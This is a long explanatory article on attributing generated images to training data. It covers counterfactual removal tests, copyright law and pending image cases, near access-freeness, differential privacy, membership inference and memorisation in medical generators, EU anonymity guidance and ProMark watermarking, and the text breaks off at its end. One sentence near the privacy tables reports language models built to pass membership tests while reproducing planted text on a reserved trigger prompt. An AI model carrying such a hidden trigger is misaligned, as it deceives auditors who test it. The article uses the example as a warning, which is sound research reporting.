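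The first experiment used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with 5,000 photographs each, and 2,048 generated images. The second fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 400 images in each of 60 artistic styles, and scored the influence of 16 of the styles on 320 generated images. In both, the researchers retrained models with one class or style left out at a time, and checked how often each method's top-ranked group matched the one found by retraining.

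| Method | Same class (CIFAR-10) | Same style |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning the group (GUDA) | 72.7% | 45.6% |
| DAS, averaged over each group | 71.6% | not tested |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| D-TRAK, summed over each group | 60.9% | not tested |
| Attribution by Unlearning, summed over each group | not tested | 4.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 6.3% |

On CIFAR-10 the method beat DAS by about one percentage point, so its main advantage there is speed. It took 2 hours, compared with 35 for DAS and 208 for retraining. On styles it clearly did better than resemblance, but for more than half of the images the style it identified still differed from the one found by retraining.

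The style experiment tests only the influence of the fine-tuning images. The models trained without a style also started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had probably already been trained on Cubist and Dadaist pictures. Leaving out 400 Cubist images removes only what fine-tuning added, so the experiment can't show where the original model learned Cubism.

Group scores don't add up to a whole either, because the model can learn the same things from different groups, and one group's effect can depend on another's. Someone paying royalties therefore couldn't simply treat the scores as shares of the picture. The method also assumes that each image belongs to one group, but a painting usually has both an artist and a style.

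### How large a group has to be

*GUDA* doesn't give a minimum group size, because its groups had either 5,000 or 400 images and it didn't vary these sizes. The style experiment does suggest that 400 images, 1.7% of the fine-tuning set, can be enough to leave a measurable effect. Unlearning and retraining identified the same style seven times as often as guessing, which wouldn't have happened if removing the images had changed nothing. But the effect was on the model's estimate of the image's probability, and may have been too small to see in a regenerated picture.

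Other experiments give a rough range for how many training images must be removed to noticeably change what a model generates. Removing one artist from ArtBench, about 24 works on average, usually changed little, while removing the 1,000 highest-ranked images from CIFAR-2 caused obvious distortion. The range is wide, and the experiments differ in training set, model and measure of change, so they don't establish a threshold.

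The effect of removing a group of images probably depends less on their number than on how much the model could still learn from the remaining images of what that group would have taught it. Removing a random 40% of a collection had little noticeable effect, while removing a smaller share chosen for its influence had a noticeable one. Removing 400 pictures in a style that nobody else uses could matter more than removing 5,000 ordinary portraits.

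A developer can find the threshold for a group by repeating the retraining test on a growing share of it, with a random-deletion control each time. The threshold is the share at which deleting the group's images changes the picture clearly more than the control does.

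## Using these tests in a copyright claim

A copyright claim over an image generator can concern two acts of copying. The developer copies pictures when it downloads them to train a model, and an image the model later generates may also be a copy. Attribution decay is relevant only to claims about the generated image.

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 of a photographer's pictures. Even if no output ever resembles any of them, the company has copied all 1,000. In the United States, whether it needed permission depends mainly on *fair use*, a defence that excuses some copying. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

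Courts are still working out how fair use applies to training. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* that a company's copying of text to build training data for a legal search tool was not fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The decision doesn't bind the California courts hearing the main image cases.

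Two San Francisco judges disagreed in June 2025 about whether AI can harm authors by flooding the market with competing works. As Paul Melcher describes on Kaptur, Judge Alsup rejected the argument in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria wrote that it would often decide such cases, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not built a record supporting it. Attribution decay doesn't weaken this argument, because the harm comes from the number of competing works, not the source of any one of them.

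Gifford told MIT that outputs unconnected to any individual piece of training data raise questions about fair use. A developer could cite decay as a sign that its model makes something new. That would be a reason to excuse the copying done for training, but wouldn't show that no copying happened.

### How a claimant proves copying

In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the US Supreme Court said that a claimant must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied original parts of the work. To decide whether there was copying, courts ask whether the defendant actually took something from the work (copying in fact) and whether the defendant took enough of what copyright protects (unlawful appropriation).

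Direct evidence of copying in fact, such as an email or an admission, is rare when the defendant is a human artist. Courts therefore let the claimant prove it indirectly, with *access* plus similarity. Access means a reasonable opportunity to see or copy the work. The claimant can show it by tracing a chain of events from the work to the defendant or by showing that the work was widely available, but a bare possibility of access isn't enough. If two works are so alike that coincidence is hard to believe, a court may infer copying with little or no separate evidence of access.

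California's federal courts used to accept weaker similarity when a claimant had strong evidence that the defendant had access to the work. The Ninth Circuit, their appeals court, dropped that rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), partly because access means less when so much is available online. So although a developer that trained on billions of pictures had access to nearly everything, a claimant still has to show as much similarity as in any other case.

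Claimants also use similarity to prove both copying in fact and unlawful appropriation. Any telling detail counts as evidence of copying in fact, including one that copyright doesn't protect, such as a shared mistake. Unlawful appropriation requires similarity in protected expression, so a shared style, idea or stock scene isn't enough.

Independent creation is a complete answer to a copyright claim, so if two photographers take nearly identical pictures of the same bridge without seeing each other's work, neither infringes. But a defendant who copied unknowingly is still liable. In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), a court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". So a developer gains little by arguing that nobody intended its model to copy.

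In the UK, the claimant must show that the defendant's work derives from the claimant's and reproduces all or a substantial part of it. Access and similarity are again the usual evidence. In *Sheeran v Chokri* (2022), the High Court decided that Ed Sheeran had not deliberately or subconsciously copied another songwriter's phrase in "Shape of You", despite similarities between the songs.

A removal test can miss the causal link, because the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 also covers indirect copying. If a model learned *A Bigger Splash* from other people's reproductions, its output could still derive from Hockney's painting, even though removing Hockney's own file from the training set would not change the output.

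### Whether a small radius refutes access

Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". They add that a company could then get around copyright protection by collecting enough pictures for attribution to decay. They are right to say "ostensibly", because a company can have a work in its training set even if the model doesn't need that work to produce the image.

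Access concerns what the defendant could have copied, while the removal test measures whether a particular output depended on a particular work. A developer can only remove a painting that was in the training set, so a company that offers the test's result in its defence concedes access. The counterfactual model had no access to the painting, but it didn't make the disputed picture.

The same reasoning would fail for a human author. A novelist who had read a rival's book couldn't prove she hadn't read it by showing that she would have written the same chapter anyway.

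A claimant may be able to prove access from public records, without any of these tests. Stability AI named the LAION collections as its source of training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. A picture's listing in those collections is strong evidence that the company had a reasonable opportunity to copy it, whatever the counterfactual radius of any output. The listing doesn't prove that the model trained on the picture, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 used only a small part of the collections.

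Judge William Orrick accepted evidence of this kind at an early stage of *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a suit by a group of artists. In October 2023 he let the cartoonist Sarah Andersen use results from a website that searches the LAION data to support her claim that Stability AI had trained on her work. He left the defendants to challenge the results during *discovery*, when each side must hand over relevant evidence.

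If a developer has published nothing about its training data, a claimant could try membership inference, but its results are weak for large pretrained models. Discovery is a far better source of evidence because it can produce the training set itself.

### What the removal test can contribute

A small radius is more useful as evidence about independent creation. If a model that never saw the painting makes the same picture from the same noise and prompt, something other than the painting can explain the likeness, which weakens the inference from similarity to copying.

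A similar picture from a model that never trained on the painting doesn't complete the defence, because the model that made the disputed picture did train on it. In the same way, a songwriter accused of copying a song they know could call a witness who wrote the same tune without ever hearing the song. The witness would make coincidence more believable, but couldn't show where the songwriter's tune came from.

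For the result to be useful evidence, the developer has to remove prints, crops, parodies and fan art along with the original, and compare the result with that of removing a random set of the same size. Otherwise, a small radius could reflect either coincidence or copying through another file.

| Issue in the claim | Evidence that bears on it | What a small radius adds |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer copy the work for training? | Dataset records, disclosed files, admissions | Nothing |
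| Did the developer have access? | The same records, or wide publication of the work | Nothing |
| Does the output derive from the work? | Distinctive shared details, repeated near-copies from one prompt | Some evidence against, if the developer removed every version |
| Does the output take protected expression? | Comparison of the two pictures | Nothing |

A large radius doesn't prove infringement either. Removing Robert Campin's works significantly changed one of Dai and Gifford's generated images, but that doesn't show the image contained anything of his that copyright would protect. (Campin died in 1444, so his paintings are out of copyright.) Removing an artist's works might change only an output's palette or brushwork, and copyright doesn't protect style.

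A developer also can't assume that the average radius for ordinary outputs applies to a near-copy. People sue over outputs that look like their work, and those outputs are the most likely to be exceptions to the average.

The law professor James Grimmelmann told MIT that attribution will probably fail for the models people care about, and that courts will need other ways to assess copying. The judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* used one. Ross had trained its tool on legal questions that Thomson Reuters said copied its headnotes, which are short summaries of points in a court's opinion. The judge compared 2,830 questions with the headnotes and the opinions, and found strong circumstantial evidence that 2,243 headnotes had been copied, according to Jenner & Block's *Court decides that use of copyrighted works in AI training*. The questions matching those headnotes closely followed their wording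 but not that of the opinions.

The opinions served as a control. Two people summarising the same opinion might use the same words because the opinion does, and comparing the summaries with the opinion ruled out that explanation. For pictures, an expert could check whether an output is closer to the disputed photograph than to other photographs of the same subject, without the model's weights or any retraining.

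Writing on Kaptur, Melcher draws a different lesson. He advises creators to stop building cases on resemblance, because Dai and Gifford found that the nearest match is so often the wrong source. That is good advice for a claim about training, but it can't work for a claim about an output, because infringement requires substantial similarity. The high false attribution rate also covers every output, however poor its closest match, so it doesn't measure how often a recognisable portrait is a coincidence.

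### Generating images until one passes

Dai and Gifford also propose a way to make images that are "guaranteed to be unattributable". A company would build its generator as a diffusion ensemble, generate an image, and calculate the image's counterfactual radius. It would keep the image if the radius was below a threshold, and otherwise try again with new noise. If 40% of images passed, it would need an average of 2.5 attempts for each image it kept. Attribution decay makes this practical, because a larger share of images pass when the model is trained on more data.

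An exact radius can still take days to calculate for a single image, so a commercial service would probably have to use differential ablation, the straight-line shortcut. Repeated attempts would then favour images whose radius the shortcut had underestimated. An exact check of each accepted image would catch those errors, but each check could again take days.

Gifford presents the method as one that companies should be obliged to use if they say their outputs don't derive from anyone's work. The public can check such a statement with an ensemble but not with an ordinary generator. The filter should also reject an image that depends on a single source, such as a memorised portrait of one person, provided that every copy of the portrait is in the same unit.

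Melcher objects that a company would gain legal protection by taking more images. If it took 1,000 paintings, many of its outputs would fail the test, but if it took a billion pictures, most would pass. He also complains that a model nobody can trace to anyone's work "is being presented as a compliance achievement".

The filter would protect against copyright claims only if courts treated a small radius as proof that an output isn't a copy, and some obvious copies would pass it. Thousands of pictures by different people show Elsa from *Frozen*. Whether a unit is one picture or all of one artist's pictures, removing any one unit leaves plenty of others from which the model can learn what she looks like. A generated Elsa could have a tiny radius and still infringe Disney's copyright in the character.

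The filter can also miss copying from the prompt. The removal test keeps the prompt fixed, so if a user uploads a photograph and asks for a new version of it, every counterfactual image will also follow the photograph. An almost exact copy of the photograph could then have a radius close to zero.

A company can fix the Elsa problem by treating all pictures of Elsa as one unit, whoever drew them. But it has to find those pictures before training, for every character it wants to cover, and a picture of Elsa with Spider-Man belongs to both characters' units. The company would also have to publish its units, threshold and distance measure, because the guarantee means little without them.

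Gifford's case is therefore strongest if the filter supplements an ordinary search for similar protected works. A company that used the filter instead of that search would be using the loophole Melcher describes.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a related guarantee based on probabilities instead of distances between pictures. They compare a model with a "safe" model that had no access to a copyrighted work $C$. In its strictest form, a model $p$ is *$k$-near access-free* for a prompt $x$ if, for every protected work $C$ and every possible output $y$,

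$$p(y\mid x)\le 2^{k}\,\text{safe}_C(y\mid x)$$

Here $k$ is a number of bits, and a smaller $k$ gives a stronger guarantee. The formula limits how much the model's access to the work can raise the probability of any output. If the safe model would make a near-copy of a painting once in a trillion attempts and $k$ is 10, the real model would make one at most about once in a billion attempts, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024.

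The guarantee depends on how rarely the safe model itself makes near-copies. If that model learned the painting from parodies and makes a near-copy once in 1,000 attempts, the limit on the probability of a near-copy for $k=10$ is above 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model without training one safe model for each work. The developer divides the training set in half, so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a model on each. For every possible output, the combined model uses the smaller of the two probabilities, scaled up so that the total is 1:

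$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two models, and $Z(x)$ is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. One of the models never trained on $C$, and the combined model gives any output at most $1/Z(x)$ times the probability that model gives it. The guarantee is therefore $k=\log_2(1/Z(x))$. If the two models overlap by half, $Z(x)$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 1, so no output is more than twice as likely as it would be without access to $C$.

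A second version is a filter much like the one Dai and Gifford propose. It generates an image with an ordinary model and keeps it only if that model was at most $2^k$ times as likely to make it as each of the two models trained on half of the data.

A small radius means that the picture made from one particular noise hardly changes when any unit is missing. Near access-freeness limits how often the model makes each picture, regardless of the noise. A picture could therefore have a large radius, because the missing work changes what this noise produces, even though the safe model makes the same picture just as often from other noise.

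Both depend on finding every version of a work. If both halves contain the *Mona Lisa*, the combined model can still reproduce it.

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran (2023) argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that guarantees like this one address the wrong problem. Privacy methods limit how much an output can reveal about any one item in the data, whereas copyright forbids only some copying. Anyone may take ideas, facts and styles from a protected work, copy a work whose copyright has expired, or quote and parody within fair use. A strict stability rule would suppress those uses too.

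The rule can also be too lenient, because protected expression often appears in many places, such as quotations, adaptations and unauthorised copies, and a model that depends on no single file may still reproduce it. The same two objections apply to the counterfactual radius, since removing Campin's works can change an output for reasons irrelevant to copyright, and removing one drawing of Elsa can leave an infringing output unchanged.

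Vyas and colleagues' definition fits copyright law well on one point, independent creation. When the data contains no other version of the work, a near-copy from a safe model would be independently created, and the guarantee limits how far the real model can depart from the safe one. The definition gives developers a good way to reduce the risk of copying, but a court would still have to compare the pictures.

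### Where the image cases stand in December 2026

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is the oldest of the main US image cases. The artists sued in January 2023, and their copyright claims are proceeding against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In August 2024 Judge Orrick let them pursue the theories that the model is itself an infringing copy and that distributing it amounts to distributing their works. According to NYU JIPEL, he noted that both theories depend on whether the AI systems contain the works in some form, and left that question for summary judgment, when a judge can decide issues without a trial.

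He also rejected Midjourney's objection that the artists hadn't said which material in their registered compilations was new, as IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reported. He ruled that each artist had at least one work with a registration that was valid on its face.

His October 2023 order was less favourable to the artists on similarity. He doubted that every output could count as a derivative work merely because the model had trained on their work, without allegations that the outputs were substantially similar to it.

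Whether a model contains a work is a separate question from whether a typical output depends on it. We can learn little from a small average radius about whether the right prompt could reproduce a particular picture, and extraction is better evidence. A claimant whose work Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion 1.4 would have a much stronger case than one relying on the model's average behaviour.

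Getty Images tried a similar theory against Stability AI in the UK. By trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK (Hogan Lovells, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*), so it dropped the training claim. It dropped the output claim after Stability blocked the prompts Getty relied on (SCL, *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*). In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the remaining claim, that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" brought into the UK, because the model doesn't store the works.

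The dropped claims set no precedent. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a December 2025 ruling of the High Court of England and Wales, the judge required the order to record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. She also gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which no court had considered for an AI model. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. According to the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, it would leave other issues open.

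Getty can still pursue its claims about training in the United States, where it says the training took place. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that Getty dropped its suit in Delaware and refiled in northern California. In April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson denied most of Stability's motion to dismiss, and the core copyright claims went on to discovery, according to AI Law Wiki's *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

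Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and the court has since joined their case with one by Warner Bros. The studios allege that Midjourney copied their work both in training and in its outputs. Their complaint shows Midjourney's pictures beside the originals, including one of Yoda with a lightsaber. Midjourney answered that training is fair use, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Accuses Disney of Trying ‘Have It Both Ways’ with AI* (2025).

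Access is unlikely to be the hard issue in the studios' case against Midjourney. In September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to hand over all the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, with captions, metadata and stored feature vectors. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) adds that a named person must declare, under penalty of perjury, that nothing is missing. The studios' experts will be able to look for every picture of Yoda, including fan art. A meaningful removal test would need all of those pictures grouped together, and the experts would still have to retrain a model without them.

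Proving similarity will take more work. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* suggests that claimants may have to prove infringement separately for each output, because outputs vary. Midjourney's subscribers have entered tens of millions of prompts connected with the studios' works, so the two sides have been working to agree on a statistical sample.

The studios don't have to reveal the prompts they tried but left out of their complaint, because the court treated these as protected legal work (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). Tushnet, a law professor, objects that this makes it harder to find out how much effort it takes to get an infringing image. That effort matters because copying rates vary so much between prompts. A Yoda that appears in half of all attempts is stronger evidence that ordinary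 use produces infringing images than one that appears only after 500 attempts. Midjourney can still look for the studios' prompts in its own records.

Midjourney has also asked the court to reject the claim that it is liable for its users' infringement. It argues that a service isn't liable merely because some users misuse it, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios reply that the Supreme Court's recent ruling on internet providers doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, as reported in Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney's motion was still pending in October 2026.

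In these cases, a court came closest to weighing attribution evidence when it considered Getty's watermarks. Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability* reports that some Stable Diffusion outputs carried distorted versions of them, and that experts on both sides agreed the cause was training on watermarked Getty images. The experts traced the marks to a large group of images, and no one needed to retrain the model because the marks had no other plausible source. Removing one watermarked photograph would probably have changed nothing. The evidence supported a trade mark claim, on which Getty partly won, but not a finding that any photograph had been copied.

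The US rulings described here deal with pleadings, discovery and timetables, and a judge doesn't weigh competing expert evidence at those stages. The *Andersen* case may be the first to reach a stage where a judge does. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) lists 8 December 2026 as the deadline for opening expert reports and 29 September 2027 as the hearing date, with no trial date. If either side relies on removal tests or attribution scores, its experts will have to explain which works they removed, how they grouped the copies, and how much the generated image changed when they removed the same number of works at random.

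## Judging a claim that scale protects privacy

Unlike an artist who is suing over a generated picture and wants to trace it to their work, people whose photographs helped to train a model usually hope that nobody can trace anything to them, so attribution decay seems to benefit them. Dai and Gifford write that models trained on enough data are "naturally endowed with a privacy property", because the faces they generate often don't depend on any one person in the training set.

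This reasoning is sound within limits. If a model would have generated the same face without any of Maria's photographs, someone who sees that face can't learn anything about her that they couldn't have learned from a model that never trained on them. They may learn what people in general look like, but they could learn that even if she had never been photographed.

Learning theorists call this kind of insensitivity *algorithmic stability*. According to *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025), a model is more likely to resist membership inference if its predictions stay the same when one training example is missing. The paper uses the strictest version, uniform stability, which limits the change for every possible example. Dai and Gifford measured the change for a sample of generated images and found that it was usually small.

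### Why a small influence can still reveal someone

Suppose 10,000 people each report a number between 0 and 100, and a website publishes the exact average, 50. One person reported 80, and leaving them out would have changed the average by only 0.003. But someone who knows the other 9,999 numbers can multiply the average by 10,000, subtract the sum of those numbers, and get exactly 80.

The website can prevent this by adding random noise to the average. Changing one person's number can move the average by at most 100/10,000, or 0.01, so noise of about that size is enough to hide anyone's contribution. The published average is still accurate to about 0.01, but the subtraction now gives the missing number only to within about 100, which is useless. With 100 people instead of 10,000, the same protection would need noise of about 1. More data therefore reduces the noise needed, but without any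 noise the subtraction would still reveal the missing number.

*Differential privacy* turns this idea into a general rule. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit, and for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The probabilities come from the method's random choices during training, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, including one person's pictures in the training set can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

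Differential privacy covers every person, every training set and every possible result, while a counterfactual radius covers one picture made from one draw of noise. Neither implies the other. The exact average has a tiny radius but is not differentially private. A model could be differentially private even if removing Maria's photographs changed which face a particular draw of noise produces, as long as each face stayed about as likely overall.

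The usual way to train a network under this rule is DP-SGD, which limits how much any one picture can change the weights in each update and then adds random noise to the update. Do and Alabi cite earlier work in which the membership tests of the time failed against diffusion models fine-tuned this way on small collections. DP-SGD lowers image quality, however, and *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) calls the trade-off severe for generative models.

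A company can also claim differential privacy with an $\varepsilon$ so large that the guarantee protects almost nobody. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) shows how much memorisation each value allows. Take any score between 0 and 1, such as the chance that a model makes a near-copy of a photograph when given the name of the person in it. When $\delta=0$, including the photograph in the training set can raise the average score by at most $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$. This limit is 0.05 for $\varepsilon=0.1$, 0.46 for $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.999 for $\varepsilon=8$. The paper is mainly about language models, but the limit holds for any training method that satisfies differential privacy.

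The unit that a guarantee protects matters as much as $\varepsilon$. If the unit is a single photograph, someone with 20 photographs in the training set gets much less protection. By Che and colleagues' formula, the limit at $\varepsilon=0.1$ rises from 0.05 for one photograph to 0.63 for 20. A guarantee for people has to treat all of a person's photographs as one unit, as Dai and Gifford did in their experiments on faces.

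### How a small average can hide one person

Suppose a company trains a model on a million photographs of 50,000 people, generates a million faces and calculates the radius for each one. For 999,990 faces the radius is 5, less than the 7 that Dai and Gifford judged imperceptible. The other ten are near-copies of an unusual portrait of one man, and their radius is 150. The average radius over all million faces is 5.001.

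About one in a thousand random samples of 100 faces would include one of the ten copies. But if the model has learned to connect the portrait with the man's name, someone who types in his name might get the portrait half the time. His risk depends on the results for that prompt, which barely affect the average.

Suppose the model also reproduces a woman's publicity portrait that 300 websites have published. If the company treats each file as a unit, the other 299 copies keep the radius for her portrait at 5, so even a check of every generated face would miss her.

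In medical AI, an attack's average success can hide the risk to individual patients. Knolle, Menten, Jungmann and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, tested membership inference on diagnostic models, which classify scans instead of generating them. For some patients the attack was almost always right, even when its overall success was close to guessing. Knolle told Physics World, for *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, that privacy that "only works on average has little meaning". Larger models exposed more patients, and groups underrepresented in the data faced the highest risk.

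Unusual features seem to raise the risk for generators too. In *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI*, generated tumours resembled tumours in the training set more closely than generated healthy anatomy resembled real anatomy. The researchers think this is because a tumour's shape and position are more distinctive, so the model treats it more like an outlier. Patients with the most sensitive scans may therefore be the least protected by a large training set.

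### What the weights reveal

The radius is based on comparing finished pictures, but someone who can download a model, or get its noise estimates for pictures they choose, can learn more than they could from the finished pictures alone.

Cha and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Flickr photographs and compared two methods of identifying the training photographs. SD-MIA, which uses only generated images, did little better than guessing, while LoFIT, which uses noise estimates, worked well. Someone judging by generated images alone might have concluded that the photographs were well hidden. LoFIT runs the network about 2,000 times per photograph with chosen inputs and doesn't need access to the weights. On a fine-tuned SDXL, it found 71.9% of the training photographs at a 1% false-positive rate.

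A diffusion ensemble could make this kind of attack easier if its maker published the separate components. Half of them would have been trained on a given person and half would not, so a photograph from the training set should have a lower error on one half than on the other. A photograph from outside the set should have about the same error on all the components. The components not trained on the person, which make the removal test possible, would also serve as the attacker's control group.

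Differential privacy applied during training protects both the weights and the images generated from them. The guarantee holds for anything calculated from the weights, however many images someone generates. If a company protected only the outputs, the standard guarantee would weaken with each image. At $\varepsilon=0.001$ per image, it would be $\varepsilon=1$ for 1,000 images together.

The bound from Che and colleagues also limits what an attacker can extract by prompting. If $\delta=0$, the attacker's chance of naming a secret is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the chance of guessing it without the model. With $\varepsilon=1$, an attacker who would guess a detail once in a million tries could name it at most about 2.7 times in a million. If the attacker could already guess it half the time, the limit gives little protection.

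### Small private collections

Hospitals want to share medical images for research without exposing patients. One proposal is to train a generator on private scans and publish its outputs, or the generator itself, instead of the scans. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues tested whether this protects patients. They trained diffusion models on four collections of scans and had each model generate as many scans as it had trained on.

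To find copies, they used a network trained to recognise the same scan after a flip, a small rotation or a change of contrast. They counted a match as a copy if it was closer than 95% of the matches between training scans and a separate set of real scans. These are the results for the better of their two designs for 3D scans and its 2D version for X-rays:

| Collection | Training scans | Training scans copied | Generated scans that were copies |
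|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

Two radiologists then examined 50 of the detected X-ray copies. Each judged 44 to be copies, though most had small differences, such as missing vessels. Publishing these "synthetic" scans would have meant publishing slightly altered scans of many patients.

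Dar and colleagues also trained X-ray models on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 images, with the same number of passes through each set. The share of training images copied fell from about 54% to 18%, but the number copied rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. This increase doesn't show that scale exposed more patients, because the detector makes more false matches when it has more generated images to search. With 20,000 generated X-rays, it flagged 9.5% of real X-rays that the model had never seen, compared with 3.8% for 5,000. These false matches could account for the whole increase, but the falling percentage still doesn't show that fewer people are at risk.

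Training for fewer passes helped more. When the models trained for a fixed number of steps, the one with 20,000 X-rays copied only 5.7% of them. Flipping and slightly rotating the images during training cut copying in the 10,000-image model from 32.6% to 5.6%, but reduced quality somewhat.

Those models were trained from scratch. Starting from a public model trained on billions of pictures doesn't protect a small private collection added later, because fine-tuning repeats the private pictures many times. Anyone judging such a claim should therefore ask how large the private collection is. If someone fine-tunes a generator on 20 photographs of one person to make portraits of them, removing that person's photographs leaves nothing to fine-tune on.

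Membership in a medical training set can itself be sensitive. If every scan in the set came from a cancer clinic, showing that someone's scan was included reveals that they were a patient there.

### What European regulators ask

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information, so companies have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board brings together the national data-protection authorities. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it considers that if a company trained a model unlawfully on personal data but can show that the finished model is anonymous, the earlier breach shouldn't affect the model's later use. The training itself still needs a legal basis.

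The board says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so a model isn't anonymous simply because it contains numbers instead of photographs. Authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone using all the means they might reasonably use could extract the personal data of any person in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. A model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that voice, for example, can never qualify.

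The words "for any data subject" mean that a low average risk doesn't establish the claim, because a single reproduced portrait can disprove it. The EDPB also tells authorities to consider direct access to the model, so filtering a website's outputs isn't enough if others can get the weights. A public model may need tougher testing than one that only employees can use. The board calls differential privacy a relevant safeguard, and warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks.

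A later draft comes very close to the removal test. In *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted for consultation in July 2026, the board asks whether someone can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data. One way to find out is to produce the data or the model again without that person's records. If the conclusion holds equally well both times, it comes from knowledge of the population, not from those records.

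This tests privacy better than the radius does because it compares what someone can infer about a named person, rather than measuring how much one picture changes. It also applies to the weights, since an investigator can try any attack on both versions.

The draft says that a technique can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. But it also says that a method that correctly infers one employee's salary hasn't identified anyone if nobody can tell which employee it got right. By that reasoning, a near-copy that appears once in a million outputs with no name attached might not count as identification, but a portrait that appears when someone types the person's name would.

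Anonymity can also depend on who holds the information. A user who sees only finished images may be unable to identify anyone in a model's training set, while the developer, who has the photographs, can. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation were open for comment until 30 October 2026, so the final text may differ (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). In separate guidance on web scraping for generative AI, the EDPB (2026) says that measures against memorisation and attacks on models are also relevant.

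| Evidence from the developer | Value for a claim that the model is anonymous |
|---|---|
| Small average radius | Weak, because it can hide exposed individuals and leaves out the weights |
| Comparison with and without one person's photographs | Strong for that person, if it covers names as prompts and attacks on the weights |
| Search for copies across many prompts | A copy of someone's photograph can defeat the claim, but finding none doesn't prove it |
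| Membership tests using noise estimates | A confident result for one person can defeat the claim, but a poor average score doesn't prove it |
| Differential privacy in training | The strongest support, if $\varepsilon$ is small and the unit is a person |

Membership tests and extraction tests can give opposite results, so a developer can't substitute one for the other. Che and colleagues built language models that passed the usual membership tests but reproduced planted text word for word when given a reserved prompt. Whoever trains the model has to arrange this, so the result is more a warning about dishonest developers than about ordinary training. Che and colleagues also proved that a model can show clear signs of memorisation even though nobody can extract the text from it.

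## Records and payment when outputs cannot be traced

Developers can seldom tell from a finished model which works shaped an image, so those who want to credit or pay contributors have to prepare before training. They can mark the training images so that the marks reappear in the outputs, or keep a list of everything the model trained on. Gifford told MIT that his results raise the question of how authors get compensated when an output can't be traced to anyone's work.

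### Marks that reappear in the output

ProMark, the watermarking method by Asnani and colleagues, gives each group of training images its own invisible mark. A group can be one artist's work, a style, a kind of object or a stock-image template.

1. The developer divides the training set into groups and gives each group a string of 160 binary digits.
2. An existing watermarking network hides a group's string in 100 random pictures. Averaging the changes it makes gives a faint pattern that hardly depends on any one picture.
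3. The developer adds that pattern to every image in the group, usually at 30% strength because full strength leaves visible blemishes.
4. The model trains on the marked images with an extra penalty. A fixed decoder tries to read the digits from the model's denoised picture, and wrong digits raise the penalty.
5. The decoder reads the digits from a newly generated picture, and the developer credits the group whose string matches best.

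Without the extra penalty, accuracy on stock images fell from 100% to 2%. The company that trains the model therefore has to cooperate. A photographer can't set this up alone by adding a pattern before publishing, as they can with marks planted to prove that a model trained on their images.

Asnani and colleagues compared ProMark at 30% strength with five methods that search for resemblance:

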